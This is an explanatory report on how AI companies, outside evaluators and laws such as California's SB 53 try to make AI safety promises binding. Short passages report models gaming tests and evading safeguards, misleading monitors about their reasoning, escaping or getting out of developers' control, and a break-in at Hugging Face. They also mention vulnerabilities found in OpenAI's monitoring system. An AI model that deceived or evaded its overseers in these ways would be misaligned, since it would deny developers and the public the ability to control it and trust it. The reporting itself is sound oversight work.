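Some of the new caution was brief. On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive over mental health concerns and could now safely relax those restrictions in most cases. He cited better safety tools, but outsiders had no published test to check whether the tools made up for the looser restrictions. OpenAI has continued to add protections for teenagers, most recently on October 30, 2026.

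Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, considers such measures inadequate. In late September 2026, he asked a court for an emergency order that would halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards, and would stop OpenAI from selling it to children. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company." thezvi, who quotes the motion, thinks it conflates several different complaints.

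## What employees and evaluators with inside access report

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release comes from OpenAI. Employees and outside evaluators see more of how AI companies make such decisions, and in autumn 2026 several of them spoke publicly. They said more about commercial pressure and the dangers of new models than about specific controls that companies had relaxed.

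### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to Huamani (2026). In his announcement, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that senior people at the companies privately fear AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade but tone this down for the press. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left because of the pressure to win and the growing difficulty of monitoring the models. He gave up his equity to leave, two months before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. That makes it hard to doubt his sincerity, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

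Coxon's testimony favours Anthropic on the narrower question of whether it had loosened its controls. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he doesn't think the company is cutting corners on safety now. He fears that competition will eventually push even a careful company into accepting more risk. The models of racing firms predict something similar, and Coxon had worked at two of those firms.

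David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's job probably gave him a closer view of releases than Coxon had. But "broken" is a judgment about the whole company and doesn't identify a control that OpenAI weakened. He also left around the time that OpenAI acted more cautiously by pausing training and cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

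Jan Leike's earlier resignation statement was more specific. When the safety researcher left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his statement. Unlike a complaint about culture, the complaint about computing power is one an auditor could check against the company's records.

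People who resign over safety are more worried than the average employee, so their views don't show what most staff think. But some who stayed are equally worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

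In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). The letter is better evidence of how widespread the worry is than any resignation. The signatures of some company leaders also suggest that the worry does not simply divide staff from management.

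### Staff who doubt the unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the story, which cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Their main worries were that reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its tests and get around safeguards, and that the most advanced models sometimes give misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

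Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Axios did not name these employees or include the executives' response to that charge. On the wider concerns, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

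Readers can't check anonymous accounts, and two dozen people could be nearly everyone who holds these views or a small sample of a large majority. The worry about deception is credible, because OpenAI gave deceptive behaviour as a reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The fear about profits is harder to assess because it concerns what executives might do. The models were still unreleased, so the story isn't evidence that either company had overruled its staff.

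Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The escape of an unreleased OpenAI research model in September showed that this is right. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic staff were already heavily using an unreleased model for programming and generating data. If companies withhold more models from the public, more of the risk will depend on internal controls, which are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

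A survey that put the same question to a random sample of staff would be more informative than resignations or anonymous interviews, but the available surveys cover other subjects. METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026 about how they used AI tools at work, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered an earlier government-commissioned report of significant safety concerns among lab workers. A survey could measure release pressure by asking whether employees had personally seen anyone shorten a test, change a filter or reword a finding to meet a launch date. Their answers would be easier to interpret than a general statement of concern.

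### How fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

METR's evidence is easier to weigh than the anonymous accounts, because METR published its findings under its own name and explained what it could see. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer affects Anthropic's safety controls, because the company's safety framework has a capability threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress.

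thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's assessment at length. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on the efficiency of training, and held about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic withheld a few things that it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes.

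Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

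METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration. By its subjective estimate, AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. In informal polls on Slack, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight. An employee who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, so the company as a whole speeds up much less.

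### An estimate just below the threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

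Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, so calling it false would be unfair. The problem is that a reader would reasonably have concluded that the company was safely below the threshold. Anthropic doesn't seem to have hidden the acceleration from METR, since it gave METR the private report. thezvi observes that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either. METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) found that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions.

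On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It made the statement in an amendment to its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. The threshold covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

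The disagreement may come down to definitions. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level. A company that counts only AI's share can therefore say that progress has not yet doubled, while an evaluator looking at the overall rate would say that it has. The data aren't precise enough to distinguish 1.8 from 2.

A late decision matters because a capability threshold has no effect until the company accepts that it has been crossed. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in the 88 days between the August report and the November filing as it used to make in six months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic also finished training two more internal models, one in August or September and the other in September or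 October. A developer can switch on a late filter for everyone who uses the model afterwards, but it can't undo the research that a model has already helped with.

Anthropic could have followed a more cautious rule and applied the stricter controls as soon as it couldn't rule out that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had done this with Astra a week before the August report, and Anthropic had done it for biological risk in 2025. Under that rule, an estimate just below two with a plausible chance of being above it would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed in August. Karnofsky describes pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that models fall short of thresholds. That may be one reason the company didn't follow the rule, but there is no direct evidence that it shaped the August report.

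### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where those conclusions depended on redacted material. It conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

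Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make it too, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart without reading what Anthropic removed. McCandlish is also the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he helps run the policy that contains the threshold.

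Redactions don't have to be this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may have more to lose from revealing how they speed up research than from revealing how they monitor their agents.

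### Who can redact, delay or veto

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Dario Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, says that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

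A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were starting work with access similar to that of employees. McCandlish describes this arrangement, which has stricter redaction rules, as separate from the study of acceleration. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's three tiers. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

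| Evaluator | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation, currently one chapter of the August risk report | Must approve publication |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six staff with office space, company hardware and access to internal systems | Can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly; no veto |
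| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's staff at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. OpenAI can ask its evaluators to delay publication, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the finding concerns a model about to go on sale.

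Apollo's terms also allow it to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a manager had cut a test short to meet a launch date. If no document recorded this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes pressure on staff one of the hardest things for Apollo to report.

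Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it, while Goodfire's work includes monitoring training runs. Neither assignment is mainly about how executives decide to release a model. METR has a wider brief at Anthropic, where its findings can cover the company's practices as well as risks and incidents. thezvi welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of partners, but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

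All these evaluators need the company's consent to continue. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access to models and free usage. Evaluators, including the outside testers who complain about short testing periods, might therefore soften their criticism to be invited back. METR's record so far suggests that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access. It criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May, and by October it had more access than any other evaluator at Anthropic. METR also lists a three-week exercise with Redwood Research, published on October 22, that found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than four weeks later.

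## Laws and other ways to make a safety promise binding

An evaluator who can work only with a company's consent can report a broken safety promise but can't make the company keep it. Laws in California, New York and the EU go further by requiring developers to write a safety framework and follow it.

### Three laws built on companies' own rules

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and the risks from models that only its staff use. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it deploys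 a new or substantially modified model, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and let safety staff report violations without retaliation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and applies from January 2027. In the EU, signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every developer of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. METR (2025) based a template framework mainly on the Code. The template has sections on how a company decides that a risk is acceptable and when it expects to reach higher risk tiers.

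| Law | Who sees the framework | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can a company weaken its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| RAISE Act | The public | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, on similar terms |
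| EU Code, under the AI Act | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | Yes, but the AI Act's own duties still apply |

SB 53 sets no minimum strength for a framework and no standard for the reasons a company gives when it weakens one. Companies must publish a change only if it is a "material modification", which the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025). Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter about timing, since Anthropic promises to publish any new version by the day it takes effect. The EU limits weakening more firmly. If a company weakened its framework too far, the Commission could find it in breach of the AI Act and, since August 2026, could fine it or require it to withdraw the model.

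SB 53 may not cover changes to filters. Raising a filter's cutoff doesn't clearly count as deploying a "substantially modified" model, and the law leaves each company to explain how it decides what does. Anthropic may not have owed the state a new report when it retrained Fable 5's biology filter in August. Loosening a filter breaks the law only if the company made a promise about that filter in its framework.

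The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small. Gallagher compares it with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company earned $1 million about every 26 minutes, and a fine of 3% of annual revenue would have been $600 million. In the earlier filter example, a penalty worked only if it exceeded what the developer gained by loosening the filter. Releasing a major model one day sooner is probably worth more than $1 million. The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

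A company may also expect not to be caught. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's whistleblower protections help only if an employee notices a breach and is willing to report it.

There is a case for letting companies decide what their safety frameworks contain. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's view that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. A company can easily correct a mistaken technical rule in its framework, but the same mistake in a statute could last for years.

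### Anthropic's two frameworks

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of existing practice and wrote that all covered models would now be "legally held to this standard." That December, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the scaling policy remained voluntary.

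Gallagher accuses Anthropic of writing a separate, much less detailed document for legal compliance. By her account, this compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic is legally bound only by vague promises, not by its detailed ones. She expects other companies to do the same. OpenAI now also has a separate document for its legal duties, but that alone doesn't show that its legal promises are weaker.

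Anthropic explains that its voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. In the current version, Anthropic adds that it wants the policy to focus on the most important measures instead of covering every legal obligation. The definitions also differ, since a catastrophic risk under SB 53 can be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, while Anthropic's policy is about dangers such as existential threats.

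These are reasonable grounds for having two documents, but they don't explain why the legal one should promise less. Anthropic could have put its main commitments, such as keeping its biology filters robust, in both. The law gives companies a motive to be vague. Suppose one company promises that its filter will block 95% of a set of test requests, but the filter blocks only 93%, while another promises "appropriate" filters and blocks 80%. Only the first has clearly broken its framework. The law then penalises the company that made the more useful promise, so a weak rule can backfire, as it does in the model by Laufer and colleagues. But if SB 53 had forced Anthropic to use its scaling policy as the legal document, the company might have cut the policy's promises sooner.

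The separation probably made little difference to the change critics care about most. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it published the new text and a long explanation, which is all SB 53 would have required if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework. The previous December, Anthropic had written that the law would stop companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly", but the law still lets them do so openly.

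Anthropic avoided a penalty for breaking the voluntary policy's promises while they were still in force. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which seems to include statements about a voluntary policy. Anthropic could be fined for lying about whether it followed the policy, but not simply for failing to follow it. The compliance framework is also broader than the voluntary policy in one respect, since it covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic dropped from the voluntary policy two months later.

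### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public, over GPT-5.3-Codex or anything else. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, but under laws older than SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state seeks court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

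The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by describing its tests as strictly controlled. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

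SB 53 was a poor fit for this case. It counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if that causes death or injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. SB 53 also lets the attorney general seek only fines, while the older laws allow injunctions. An injunction would bind OpenAI more tightly than anything in its framework, because only a court could lift or change it. But if a judge ordered specific safeguards that proved useless or quickly became outdated, OpenAI would have to keep them until the court agreed to a change.

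Private groups can't enforce SB 53. But earlier in November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law, and they too are asking for an injunction (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If courts accept such suits, developers will no longer be able to count on a cautious or sympathetic attorney general.

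OpenAI has asked California to close one of the gaps in SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had just introduced such monitoring itself, and a law would make it harder for the company to withdraw it. The law would also impose the cost of monitoring on OpenAI's rivals, so the proposal benefits the company as well as safety.

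### Lawmakers who postpone or override

Legislators can break promises too. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to start on August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed those duties to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The delay doesn't cover the duties on the most capable general-purpose models.

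The case for postponement is that the technical standards, which tell companies how to meet the law's general requirements, weren't ready. The bodies writing them had missed their original deadline of April 2025. Without the standards, each company would have had to guess how to comply, and a wrong guess would have hurt small companies most.

However, people whom these systems judge will wait another 16 months for protection, and companies that prepared on time have spent money that their slower rivals saved. Companies may also learn from the delay not to prepare for the next deadline, much as people build on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain when they expect levees. If enough companies are unready, a government will usually prefer to move the date. The European Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. That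 would have tied the delay more closely to its justification, but anyone able to slow down the standards could then have delayed the law.

In the United States, the threat to SB 53 comes from the federal government. By its own terms, the law yields to federal law and to any federal contract with which it strictly conflicts, so a military contract could override it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order discouraging state regulation of AI. According to Gallagher, the White House's March 2026 recommendations would override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level.

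The argument for federal law is that complying with many different state rules is expensive. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests that the states' experiments could serve as a blueprint for a national framework, and finds that only the modest proposals, which mirror what companies already do, have become law. But the case for overriding state rules is weak if no federal rules take their place. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls it absurd for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do the same (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only with a rigorous federal system, and only on the subjects that system covers.

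The possibility of a federal override affects how much a developer invests in compliance in a similar way to time inconsistency, since the rule may not last. An override wouldn't strictly be time inconsistency, because the federal government never made California's promise.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies could also bind themselves to each other. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers on safety, recommends conditional commitments for measures that would be costly and ineffective if one company took them alone. A company would promise to act if it were assured that all other leading developers would too, and would explain how the others could provide that assurance.

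Whether a conditional promise ever takes effect depends on its wording. Suppose three companies each promise to delay their next model once the other two have delayed theirs. All three can keep this promise forever without delaying anything. If each instead promises to delay from March 1, provided the other two have signed the same promise by then, the third signature commits all three to the delay. Anthropic's current promise to match its rivals is closer to the first kind, because it depends on them being safe first.

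Requiring every rival to join also makes the promise fragile. If five rivals decide independently and each is 90% likely to join, the chance that all five join is only 59%. Anthropic has a less demanding promise that depends on only one competitor. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to provide equally good protection, though it won't necessarily delay a model.

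A conditional promise binds only the companies that make it, and unless they sign an enforceable contract, any of them can undo it by leaving or by rewriting its policy. If the safeguard turns out to be unnecessary, the promise will have done relatively little harm, because no participant will have fallen behind another. Customers would still have faced needless delays or false positives, and developers that never joined would have gained an advantage.

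In September 2026, Amodei and other company heads called for pacing AI development, which applies the same idea to the whole industry, but their calls aren't binding. A binding version would need a limit that outsiders can measure, and the obvious candidate is the computing power used in training. A limit on computing power alone might not slow much of the progress it was meant to, because METR found that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A limit on releases wouldn't cover models that companies use internally.

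American companies might also need the government's permission to agree on a slower pace, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Anthropic's policy favours having third parties decide whether every leading developer's safety case is adequate, with countries coordinating their standards. Companies couldn't undo such a system alone, but a government could repeal it or decline to join. If the danger proved smaller than people feared, everyone would have waited longer than necessary for useful models, including medical ones. An adaptive speed limit would shorten that wait by rising as reassuring evidence came in.

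### Auditors, private regulators and approved changes

Independent audits would address ARI's complaint that nobody checks compliance. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give an auditing industry time to develop. The final law left them out, although Wiener thinks they could return under California's next governor. Anthropic's voluntary policy promises an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures, not of whether the results were safe. Its board could also drop that promise without the act of the legislature needed to remove a legally required audit.

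An audit checks whether a company follows its rules, so it is easy to pass if the rules are weak. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework is easy to follow. If a rule is mistaken, an audit adds to the wasted work, because staff also have to collect evidence that they obeyed it. Evaluators embedded in a company can look beyond the written rules.

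For better rules, Gallagher looks to a proposal for regulatory markets by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide the outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them. She compares this with financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal agency oversees it. A private regulator could correct a bad rule faster than a legislature, and in the meantime the rule would affect only that regulator's clients.

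Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. There are only a few leading developers, so losing one as a client would hurt a regulator. The government would have to take away the licences of regulators that were too lenient, but it might not be able to identify them, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient regulator could have a clean record for years.

Medical device regulation controls changes after release more directly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how the FDA can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation, and how it handles AI devices that change after they go on sale. The manufacturer submits a plan that sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

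A similar plan for Fable 5 could have allowed Anthropic to replace the biology filter whenever a new one caught at least as many harmful requests on a secret test. Anthropic could then have reduced false positives as fast as its engineers could build better filters, but could have accepted a lower catch rate only with a regulator's permission. The main drawback would be that the test could become outdated. A filter might then pass even though new jailbreaks could defeat it, or a better one might fail because it no longer blocked requests that experts now considered harmless. The FDA's experience doesn't show how well this would work for general-purpose models, because most of the AI devices it had authorised by early 2025 were narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI.
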